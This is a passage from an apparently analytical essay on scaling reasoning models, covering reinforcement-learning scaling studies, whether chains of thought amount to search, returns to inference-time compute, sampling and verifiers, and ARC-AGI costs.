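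More pretraining helps too. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to study both stages with a manageable amount of compute. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, trained them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied GRPO to chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it got every move of the solution right.

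The models that predicted human games better after pretraining also solved more puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more data improved faster. The best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. Shen and colleagues found a similar effect of longer pretraining in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. Pretraining and reinforcement learning seem to complement each other, at least in small models. This suggests that a plateau in reinforcement learning may partly reflect a weak base model, which more computation in pretraining could improve.

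They also warn that a sigmoid's ceiling can't be estimated reliably unless training continues until the gains have nearly stopped. Most of their own runs were too short for that. Over the range they tested, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added about the same amount to the score, which is consistent with either a distant ceiling or none.

Another way to avoid the problem is to use a measure with no upper limit. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did this in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, using two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Their agents were small neural networks that learned from scratch, with no language model involved. The usual measure, average score, was hard to extrapolate, so they compared every pair of agents on the same set of game levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and converted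 the results into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players.

Elo ratings rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times the compute therefore gets the higher score on about four levels out of five. The trend held in training runs with up to a hundred times more compute, a far longer extrapolation than in the language-model studies, and led to a record score on Craftax.

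This is some of the best evidence that returns to reinforcement learning can be steady and predictable, but it has two weaknesses. Elo ratings depend on who wins, not by how much, so they can keep rising even as improvements become very small. And in Craftax, the best model size fell over one stretch as compute increased, contrary to the overall trend. Zheng and colleagues connect this to a known problem in which learning one part of a task interferes with learning another, and they argue that reliable scaling laws won't exist for every environment.

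### How much a model learns from each attempt

Even if the gains continue, they may take too much compute to matter. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, gives one reason in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a model receives the correct token immediately after each prediction. Ord estimates that this provides up to 16 bits of information per token at the beginning and about 3 bits for most of the training. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model has to write a whole attempt before it gets any feedback, and that feedback provides at most 1 bit.

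The result of an attempt provides a full bit of information only if the model had a 50% chance of succeeding. At a success rate of 0.1%, it provides about 0.01 bits on average. Ord assumes that an early reasoning model uses roughly 10,000 tokens per attempt, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. For long tasks that take an agent a million tokens, the maximum is a hundred times lower. He concludes that reinforcement learning provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information for the same amount of computation.

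R1-Zero falls within Ord's range. Its 5.3 million attempts during reinforcement learning provided at most 5.3 million bits of information about which answers were right, while pretraining provided about 44 trillion bits, at 3 bits per token. Pretraining used about 27 times as much compute, so reinforcement learning provided roughly 300,000 times less information per unit of compute.

But less than a megabyte of feedback raised R1-Zero's AIME score about fivefold, so the amount of information is a poor guide to its value. Ord partly accepts this, noting that success or failure is almost always relevant to the task, while much of the text on the internet, such as the exact wording of a careless comment, has very little value. The figures are also upper limits, and a model may learn much less in either kind of training.

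His best guess is that the drawback is a lack of breadth. Pretraining improved models at thousands of tasks that nobody had specifically targeted, while reinforcement learning may mostly improve them at the tasks developers choose. If this hypothesis is true, learning would still scale with computation, as Sutton claims, but only in areas where someone had supplied suitable tasks and a verifier.

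Developers can also try to get more information out of each attempt. Ord mentions giving credit for partial success, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. The Chinese company Xiaomi uses a related method in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). A program called a grader compares a group of attempts with one another, so two solutions that pass the same tests can get different rewards. The grader accounted for 12.7% of the cost of reinforcement learning for Xiaomi's larger model. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* treats this as a general trade-off, in which rewards that carry more information than pass-or-fail also take more computation.

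### The cost of further gains

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord separately argues from OpenAI's charts that gains from reinforcement learning require very large increases in compute. In the o1 announcement, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase, whereas a hundredfold increase in inference-time compute achieved the same gain. A later chart shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute across o1 and o3. The gains continued throughout that range, which is the longest in the public evidence on reasoning models.

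Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that this evidence is thin, because OpenAI removed the compute figures from the original chart and the slopes depend on few points. Ord's paper partly addresses this objection by using a version of the chart that shows relative compute. Epoch AI's stronger point is that better algorithms can make the curve steeper. In the comparison by Khatri and colleagues, which used far less compute than OpenAI did, ScaleRL's slope was more than twice GRPO's. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was still a small part of total cost.

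This is a good reply to Ord, but it gives little support to the view that computation alone explains the progress, because the better returns would come from researchers improving the algorithms and the training tasks. Such improvements are compatible with Sutton's view if they are general ways to use more computation, as most of those in ScaleRL are.

The compute used for reinforcement learning has grown quickly. Khatri and colleagues report that the jump between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 was similar to the one from o1 to o3. Ord reproduces a chart from the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 which suggests that xAI was using about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. For R1-Zero, six months earlier, the proportion was less than 4%.

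Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro and $0.9 million for the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash. The larger figure is about 13 times DeepSeek's estimate for R1-Zero, though the two companies may price GPU time differently. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, compared with R1-Zero's 512, and attempts averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that scores on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, rose steadily with spending, from 58.4 to 72.6 for Pro and from 48.7 to 65.7 for Flash. Ord's information problem should be most severe on long agent tasks like these, yet the models still improved a lot. But Xiaomi's results come from one run per model, so they don't show how much of the gain a simpler recipe would have produced.

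Early growth in reinforcement learning budgets added little to total training costs because the budgets started from almost nothing. In Ord's illustration, o1's reinforcement learning added 1% to the cost of pretraining, so a tenfold increase would raise the total by only about 9%. Once a company spends equal amounts on reinforcement learning and pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each later one multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord estimated in November 2025 that reinforcement learning compute had already grown about a millionfold while total training costs had at most doubled. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. Sutton's essay relies on computation getting cheaper, but if the computation available for a given price doubles every 18 months, the rate in his old slides, a millionfold increase for the same money would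 take 30 years.

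## Whether a chain of thought is a search

When a reasoning model thinks for longer, its chain of thought could be a search through possible solutions or a long calculation. Premise 1 could hold in either case, but reasoning models would be a counterpart to the Go programs only if the chain of thought is a search.

### The parts of a search

*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) defines a problem by its possible states, a rule for which states can directly follow each state, a starting state and a set of goal states. In Sudoku, the states are partly filled grids, each step writes a digit in an empty cell, and the goal is a full grid that obeys the rules. A search also needs a way to evaluate states and a limit on how many it can examine.

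The procedure must also generate at least two alternatives at some state and evaluate them to decide which to follow or keep. A procedure that produces only one next step at each state isn't a search, however much computation it uses.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that DeepMind trained without human games, is the standard example of combining search with learning. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a neural network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The program uses these outputs to guide Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible moves and searches more heavily in the branches that score well.

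Each pass through the tree, called a simulation, starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + U(s,a), \qquad U(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions that move $a$ has led to, $P$ is the network's probability for the move, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 0.6 and another 0.2. After 11 tries of the first and none of the second, $U$ is proportional to 0.05 for the first and 0.2 for the second, so the search will try the second move unless the first has a clearly better average. When a simulation reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. During training, the program ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds.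 It then chose among the moves according to how often it had tried each.

These searches also supplied the training targets. The search usually finds much stronger moves than the network's first guesses, so DeepMind trained the network to guess what the search would choose. The quantity that training minimizes is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term measures how far the predicted result, $v$, is from the actual result, $z$. The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities, $\mathbf{p}$, approach those from the search, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The third discourages large weights. A better network then makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

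In the final tournament, with five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, playing whichever move had the highest probability, was rated 3,055. By the usual Elo formula, it would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games. It was slightly weaker than the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. Search also contributed to the network's rating, because the network learned from the moves that search selected.

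### Cases that are harder to classify

Sampling many answers and keeping the best one is a very shallow search. The question is the starting state, each complete answer is a successor, and a verifier compares the answers at the end. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* that this method wastes computation, because it finishes attempts that went wrong early and may write out the same correct steps many times. With a score for partial solutions, a program could abandon a bad attempt and restart from any earlier promising point, which is enough to carry out any tree search. In one test they cite, tree search was nearly four times as efficient as independent sampling on a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to make 24.

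A model is also searching when, in its chain of thought, it tries an approach, rejects it and goes back to an earlier point. Each state is the question plus the working so far, the model proposes and evaluates the next steps, and the token limit is the budget. But a rejected branch stays in the text and affects everything the model writes afterwards. This may help the model avoid repeating a mistake, or may distract it. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the model also has no separate program to record which branches it has tried.

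Suppose a model adds a column containing 48, 37 and 95 by writing 48, then 85, then 180. Each total depends on the one before, and the model generates no alternatives, so this is serial computation, meaning steps that happen one after another, rather than search. If the model adds the column again from the bottom, gets a different total and selects one of the two, it has generated and compared two candidates, which is a small search. A single chain can therefore contain both serial computation and search.

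### What serial computation adds

A chain of thought could make a model more capable without any search. Most language models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers once for each token. If the model answers immediately, the number of layers limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence, however long the question is. A written chain removes this limit, because the model can read its earlier results and continue from them.

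Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that, without a chain of thought, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers of simple logic gates can solve. With $T$ steps of chain of thought, it can solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can solve.

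They also trained transformers on four tasks. One was iterated squaring, in which the model repeatedly squares a number and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Starting from 3 and dividing by 77 gives 9, 4, 16 and 25. When the divisor is large and its factors are unknown, nobody has found a way to skip ahead. Chains of thought greatly improved accuracy on this task and on two others that probably can't be split into parallel parts, especially in transformers with few layers. The fourth task, adding numbers and taking the remainder, is easy to do in parallel, and a single layer was enough for its simplest version. So adding a column of numbers doesn't strictly require a chain of thought, although writing out the running totals may still help a real model.

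The length of the chain matters too. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a chain adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, but adds much more if it grows in proportion. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that there is no length, from that point on, at which further steps stop mattering:

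$$\mathrm{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon})$$

Transformers can solve some yes-or-no problems in about $n^{1.01}$ chain-of-thought steps but not in about $n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the question. With no limit on length, a chain can imitate any computer program by using its tokens as memory, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

In this theoretical sense, the benefit of thinking longer has no limit. But the theorems only show what a transformer could do with suitable weights, which training may never find. They also don't show whether real chains are searches, because a chain that can imitate any program can imitate programs that search as well as programs that don't.

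If a problem is inherently serial, taking more samples in parallel cannot replace a longer chain. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that answering mathematical questions, simulating many interacting bodies, and making sequences of decisions are all serial problems. This conjecture is about the hardest cases, and the paper allows that parallel methods may solve most practical cases or give good enough approximations.

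### The case for implicit search

Xiang and colleagues argue that hard problems require search and that ordinary training text leaves it out. Textbooks contain finished proofs but not the failed attempts that came before them. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, about a line that rotates around a set of points. The solution takes a few sentences and no advanced knowledge, yet only a handful of the roughly 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard tools that didn't work, while those who succeeded experimented with the geometry. A model that has learned only from finished solutions has seen very little of this process.

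Xiang and colleagues suggest that o1 learned to carry out, within its chain of thought, the exploration that written solutions leave out. On the easiest problems in a competition mathematics set, o1 wrote about as many tokens as the human solutions contained. On harder problems it wrote far more, and its lead over most older models grew. Its published reasoning also returned to earlier points, repeated steps and changed direction abruptly, as did chains that Xiang and colleagues had built from tree searches.

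This resemblance suggests search, but a confused calculation might also repeat itself and change direction abruptly. Xiang and colleagues hypothesize that OpenAI included examples of search in o1's training data, without claiming that o1 runs a tree search when it answers. Such examples may not be necessary, since R1-Zero learned to reconsider its work through reinforcement learning that included none.

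OpenAI's researchers interpret o1 similarly. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Hunter Lightman recalled reading chains in which the model got stuck, wrote that something was wrong and stepped back to find another path. He had doubted that a model that predicts one token after another would ever do this. Noam Brown compared o1 with AlphaGo, which took around 30 seconds per move and played noticeably worse than top humans if it had to move instantly. Monte Carlo tree search suited Go but not poker, which he had worked on earlier, while o1's longer thinking works in many domains. Brown seems to consider search and serial computation compatible, though. In his lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, he calls chain of thought "inherently serial" and contrasts it with sampling many answers in parallel.

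There is good evidence that language models can learn to search in text. In one experiment that Xiang and colleagues describe, researchers trained models on written records of the search algorithm A* finding paths through mazes. These models did better than models trained only on the final paths, and their advantage grew with the size of the maze.

Search-like habits also seem to help reinforcement learning, at least in a game that rewards trying combinations. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) studied Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, and found that models improved much more if they already tended to check their work and backtrack. A small amount of training on these habits enabled large gains in models that had lacked them.

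### What studies of the chains have measured

Studies of actual chains give a less favorable picture. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 400 of R1's chains, 100 from each of four kinds of task. GPT-4o labeled the parts of each chain, and the researchers checked its labels. R1 typically restates the problem, works through to a first answer, reconsiders it in a series of usually shorter cycles and then commits to a final answer. In some cycles it tries a new approach and finishes it, in some it abandons a new approach partway, and in many it goes back over ideas it has already examined. The researchers call this last behavior rumination and found it more common on harder mathematics problems.

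One question was how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them want to sit together. R1 first found the right answer, 720. It then fixed one person's seat and got 240, kept comparing the two methods, and had reached 480 by its twentieth cycle. It generated alternatives but evaluated them too poorly to identify the right one. Marjanović and colleagues liken the cycles to sampling several answers in sequence and looking for agreement, which would make them a shallow kind of search.

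*First Try Matters* (2025) measured how often this reconsideration helps. Across eight models, usually less than 2% of the reflections after a first candidate answer changed a wrong answer to a right one. Final accuracy depended mostly on whether the first candidate was correct. This is strong evidence that models don't succeed mainly by revising finished answers. But a model might reject several approaches before it completes one, and a count that starts at the first candidate answer leaves out that part of the search.

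Lu and colleagues set a higher standard. They call an exploration systematic if every step is legal, it reaches a goal, and it includes no unnecessary states. They argue that reasoning models wander instead, and use a simple model to show why this matters. Suppose a solver has to make $d$ two-way decisions to reach any of $m$ solutions, and at each decision it keeps the branch it needs with probability $q$. Its chance of success is

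$$p = 1 - (1 - q^{\,d-1})^m$$

If $q$ is 0.95 and there is one solution, the solver succeeds 63% of the time with 10 decisions but only 8% with 50. If there are ten solutions, it succeeds more than 99.9% of the time with 10 decisions and 57% with 50. A solver that often overlooks branches can therefore appear almost perfect on easy problems and then fail on deeper ones. The formula treats the solutions as independent, which is unrealistic when they share branches, but the general point is sound.

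In their main test, six models, including R1 and OpenAI's o3, had to list every distinct ordering of a set of items. All six found a smaller share of the orderings as the total grew, and the share fell faster for the smaller models. When asked to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, one model repeated the same loop 90 times until it ran out of tokens.

These failures of search don't show that the models aren't searching. AlphaGo Zero would also fail by this standard, since it revisits the same positions constantly and drops most moves without ruling them out. Listing every ordering is also an unusual task, because most problems require only one solution.

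In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the search affects the decision. They had models play four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board, then used GPT-5 to convert 9,696 chains from 14 models into trees of the moves each chain considered. Models with larger trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B also produced larger trees and won more games at a higher effort setting, with the same weights. Chen and colleagues regard this as causal evidence that search helps. It shows that more thinking helps, but the extra tokens may also have helped the model read the board more accurately.

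The models looked ahead 1.78 moves on average, counting both players' moves, compared with an estimated 4 to 6 for humans. Chen and colleagues took the human figure from a model fitted to people's choices, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Considering more first moves predicted winning, but looking further ahead made no significant difference once they controlled for the number of first moves considered. For every model they tested, a formula that judged only the position after the first move predicted the model's choices better than one that used the whole tree. The first formula alone was right on 1,236 turns, and the second alone on 512. When they cut paragraphs from the chains, the choice of move again depended mainly on the shallow positions. So the models compare alternatives, but they seem to make little use of the deeper parts of the search they write out.

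In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested models on Go problems in which the player must save or capture a group of stones. They scored each chain of thought partly on how little effort went into wrong first moves and how early the right one appeared. Most models scored much closer to a tree search with no trained network than to KataGo, a Go program that combines search with a neural network. Kimi-K2.5, the strongest open model, solved 52% of the easy problems when given four first moves to choose from, but only 28% when it had to find candidates itself.

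This result partly supports the first view, because unguided search is still search. Stronger models did better mainly because they found the right move earlier and kept working on it. AlphaGo Zero's network does something similar for its tree search. But a model that guessed the right move and considered nothing else would also get an excellent score, so the measure can't fully separate good search from good intuition.

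All these studies depend on the written chain, and the developers of most leading commercial models release only summaries of it. Some search may also leave no written trace. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a model that reasons without writing, by passing information repeatedly through the same layers. On multiple-choice questions, it spread its probability over several answers before settling on one, and in 32% of cases it dropped an answer it had favored early on. Ordinary reasoning models have a different design, so this shows only that unwritten search is possible.

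### Search during training

Training with GRPO includes a search whether or not the chain of thought is itself one, since it samples several attempts and reinforces the successful ones. Xiang and colleagues describe a simpler method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, which repeatedly samples attempts and trains the model to imitate only those that reach the right answer. Both methods resemble AlphaGo Zero's cycle, in which search finds something better than what the model usually does and learning makes the model do it more often.

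The search in R1-Zero's training is much cruder. AlphaGo Zero's search provided a separate target for every move, while R1-Zero's verifier gave a single verdict on an attempt that could contain thousands of tokens. AlphaGo Zero also continued to run its tree search after training. R1 has only its chain of thought, unless someone samples several answers. (DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempt to add explicit tree search is part of the later question of how much human knowledge the recipe contains.)

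If chains of thought are searches, premise 1 is true in the fullest sense. Training improves the models through learning, longer thinking improves them through search, and each makes the other more useful, as in Go. If the chains are mostly serial calculation, premise 1 is still true, because reinforcement learning taught the models to write useful chains and a search during training found the ones to reinforce. But the gains from thinking longer would then come partly from calculation that is neither search nor learning. Sutton's list of two methods would be incomplete, though this would still fit his broader claim that general methods win by using more computation.

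The evidence suggests that a chain of thought is partly a search, to a degree that varies with the problem. Reasoning models generate and reject alternatives, but their searches are shallow and repetitive, and the models often act on only part of what they find. Premise 1 is therefore better supported for learning than for search at inference.

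## Returns to computation spent at inference

OpenAI's plot showed o1's accuracy rising as it thought for longer, whether or not that thinking counts as search. Premise 2 requires gains like these to keep growing as computation grows. How long the gains continue depends largely on how developers use the computation.

A model can spend more computation at inference by writing one longer chain of thought, by answering the same question many times in parallel and returning its most common answer, or by having a verifier choose among the parallel answers. Noam Brown says in his slides that a very long chain eventually becomes too slow, while parallel samples arrive sooner but use computation less efficiently.

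### Repeated attempts

Parallel sampling is the easiest method to analyze. If a model solves a problem on a fraction $p$ of its attempts, it fails on $1-p$ of them. When the attempts are independent, the chance that all $k$ of them fail is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If the model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, 64 attempts give it a 96% chance of at least one success, because 0.95⁶⁴ is about 0.038. Another 64 attempts cut the chance of failure from 3.8% to 0.14%. For any single problem, the chance of failing every attempt falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

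To estimate pass@k in practice, researchers draw $N$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of $k$ samples would include at least one of them:

$$1 - \binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

With four samples and one correct, half of the possible pairs include the correct one, so pass@2 is 50%. Putting the observed success rate of 25% into the simpler formula would give 44%, and estimates made that way are too low on average. (Researchers also use pass@k to compare base models with trained ones, which is a separate dispute.)

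A test score is an average over many problems, and it rises far more slowly. Here is a made-up test with equal numbers of problems at four levels of difficulty:

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
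| Average | 14% | 36% | 61% | 85% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts adds between 22 and 25 points to the average, so the average would be almost a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The gains are this steady because the problems vary in difficulty. The easy ones soon have nothing left to gain, and the hard ones need ten or a hundred times more attempts before they contribute much. If every problem had a 14% success rate on each attempt, ten attempts would solve 78% of them and a hundred would solve practically all. Such a line can therefore reflect the mix of problems on the test as much as the method.

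Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved exactly when the average follows a power law. Let $f(p)$ be the density of problems with success rate $p$. For large $k$ and under mild conditions,

$$-\log(\text{average pass@}k) \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b} \quad\text{if and only if}\quad f(p) \approx C\,p^{\,b-1} \text{ near } p = 0$$

$C$ and $b$ are positive constants, and $\Gamma(b)$ depends only on $b$. Once the model solves most problems, the left side is close to the share of problems it still fails. Ten times as many attempts cut that share to a tenth if $b$ is 1, but only to half if $b$ is 0.3. $b$ is smaller when more of the problems have success rates close to zero.

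Schaeffer and colleagues found that when small language models made repeated attempts at 128 competition mathematics problems, failure fell exponentially on each problem, while the average followed a power law. One model was an exception in tests that tried to make models produce harmful answers. It produced them for every prompt within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard cases, and the attackers' average success rose faster than any power law. In tests on simulated data, estimating the spread of difficulty directly let the researchers forecast the power law with 100 to 10,000 times less computation than the usual method.

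### Picking out the right answer

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured curves of this kind with up to 10,000 samples per problem. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, kept rising for almost every model. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on a set of programming contest problems. The even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on mathematics problems, though the check compared only final answers, so the 57% probably includes many lucky guesses. Sampling can't help in practice if the chance of success is practically zero. The Pythia models solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training data contained less code.

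Coverage is useful only if something can identify the right answer, as a test suite can in programming. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model also solved more issues than one attempt with GPT-4o, at less than a third of the cost. But the same tests both selected and scored the answers, and a programmer fixing a new bug often has no such tests.

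For mathematics problems without an automatic check, Brown and colleagues chose among sampled answers by majority vote or with a reward model, which is trained to score answers. When they increased the samples from 100 to 10,000, an 8-billion-parameter model's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The accuracy of their best selection method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, so it still chose a wrong answer for more than half the problems.

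Accuracy from majority voting levels off because more samples only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often. If a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes over many wrong answers, the right answer will win almost every vote with enough samples. If it instead gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more samples make that wrong answer more likely to win. The score therefore approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right. Noam Brown puts the plateau at fewer than 100 samples. His example is Minerva, an earlier model for mathematics, whose score rose from 33.6% to 50.3% with voting.

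A verifier that makes mistakes similarly limits the gains from sampling. Say one answer in 1,000 is right, and the verifier accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 samples, it would accept 10 right answers and about 100 wrong ones, so an answer picked at random from those would be right about 9% of the time. Drawing a million samples wouldn't change that proportion. Even test suites are imperfect. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. For 35 of 122 programming contest problems, the tests rejected solutions that the data set listed as correct.

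Better verifiers can raise the plateau. Brown and colleagues graded 105 chains of thought that had reached correct answers to grade-school math problems and found that over 90% were sound, so a better verifier would have had sound reasoning to detect. That may be why o1 scored higher on the AIME with a learned scoring function than with majority voting, though the scoring function also had more samples to choose from. However, building a better verifier takes learning as well as more samples.

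### Dividing a fixed budget

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which appeared a month after *Large Language Monkeys*, examined how best to use a limited amount of inference compute. The researchers tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition mathematics problems, which they sorted into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them.

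They trained a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and compared several ways of using it. The simplest was to sample complete solutions and choose among them. Beam search uses the scores while the solutions are being written. With a budget of 16, for example, the language model writes 16 possible first steps, the search keeps the four that score highest, and the model writes four continuations of each. This repeats until the solutions are complete.

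Beam search did much better than choosing among complete solutions when the computation budget was small, but often did worse when it was large. On easy problems, its accuracy fell as the budget grew, because it found wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Some ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others were only one or two steps long. A more powerful version that looked several steps ahead before scoring did worst overall. A stronger search can therefore reduce accuracy if it exploits the verifier's mistakes. Beam search consistently helped on harder problems, but no method made much progress on the hardest ones.

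Snell and colleagues also trained the model to revise its own answers. Easy problems benefited most from using the whole budget for successive revisions, since the first attempt was usually close. Harder ones benefited more from a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. By choosing the best method for each level of difficulty, they matched or nearly matched ordinary sampling with about a quarter of the computation. That figure excludes the computation used to judge each problem's difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem, far more than the budgets they were comparing.

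They then gave the smaller model extra inference compute and compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered once, using the same total computation for each. The smaller model did better on easy and intermediate problems, and on some hard ones when it had few questions to answer relative to the size of its pretraining. On the hardest problems, pretraining a larger model was the better use of computation. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports more extreme cases, including a model with 1 billion parameters that beat one with 405 billion on a similar test. It also finds that the best method depends on the model, the process reward model and the difficulty of the problem. Extra inference compute can replace a lot of training, but mostly on problems the smaller model already has some chance of solving.

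### Exchanging training for search

Jones (2021) studied the same trade-off three years earlier in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, in a setting where the score has a clear meaning. He used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces to connect their own sides of the board. He trained about 200 neural networks with the AlphaZero method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9.

Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, until the programs reached perfect play. A player with twice as much compute as its opponent won about two-thirds of the time. The compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each increase in board size. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar returns to training in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago.

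Jones then took networks he had already trained and varied the size of their tree search from 1 position to 512. As search increased, each network's playing strength followed an S-curve, rising a lot at first and then levelling off. Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the search needed to reach a given strength by a factor of about fifteen.

Jones was surprised that training and search were so easy to exchange, since search takes so much less computation in total. His explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. But search has to be repeated for every move. Suppose a model that followed the Hex ratio cost $1 million to train and $15 per answer. Spending $10 million on training would reduce the cost of each answer to $1, and the extra $9 million would pay for itself after about 640,000 answers. A company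 with hundreds of millions of users would choose more training, whereas someone who wants one very difficult answer would do better to pay for more search.

### The cost of a straight line

OpenAI's logarithmic plot for o1 shows the AIME score rising from about 20% to 80% with a hundredfold increase in inference compute, so each further 30 points required ten times as much compute. If a score of 20% cost $1 per question, 50% would cost $10 and 80% would cost $100. One extra point would cost about 8 cents per question at 20% and about $8 at 80%.

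Logarithmic returns are largely compatible with Sutton's argument. He relies on computation getting exponentially cheaper, and if it does, logarithmic returns produce steady progress over time. At the rate in his old slides, the price of computation falls tenfold in about five years. That would add 30 points on the AIME at the same cost per question without any new ideas, though developers who want the gain sooner have to spend more per question.

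The best public record of these costs comes from ARC-AGI-1, the first version of François Chollet's visual puzzles. Four years of larger and better language models had taken the top score from 0% to 5%, according to ARC Prize. The reasoning models did much better, as these figures from ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) show:

| System | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
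|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 14% | 11,000 | $0.11 |
| R1 | 15.8% | 6,000 | $0.06 |
| o1, low | 20.5% | 7,000 | $0.43 |
| o1, medium | 31% | 13,000 | $0.79 |
| o1, high | 35% | 22,000 | $1.31 |
| o3 preview, low | 75.7% | 335,000 | $20 |
| o3 preview, high | 87.5% | 57 million | $3,400 |

ARC Prize calls the improvement in o1 and o3 logarithmic, but the gains may be slower than that. From low to medium effort, o1 gained about 12 points per doubling of tokens, and from medium to high it gained about 5. The o3 preview gained less than 2 points per doubling, though it also had fewer unsolved puzzles left. On 100 puzzles, its low setting would cost $2,000 and solve about 76, while its high setting would cost $340,000 and solve about 88, or more than $28,000 for each additional puzzle. The large jump from o1 to the o3 preview can't be attributed to extra tokens alone, because OpenAI had also changed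 the training.

A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5%. OpenAI said this cost roughly 390 times less than the o3 preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. That is about $9 per puzzle, or $12 based on the preview cost of $4,500 per puzzle given in DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*. In November 2026, GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 all scored 98.5%, according to ARC Prize, so the test can no longer distinguish between the best models.

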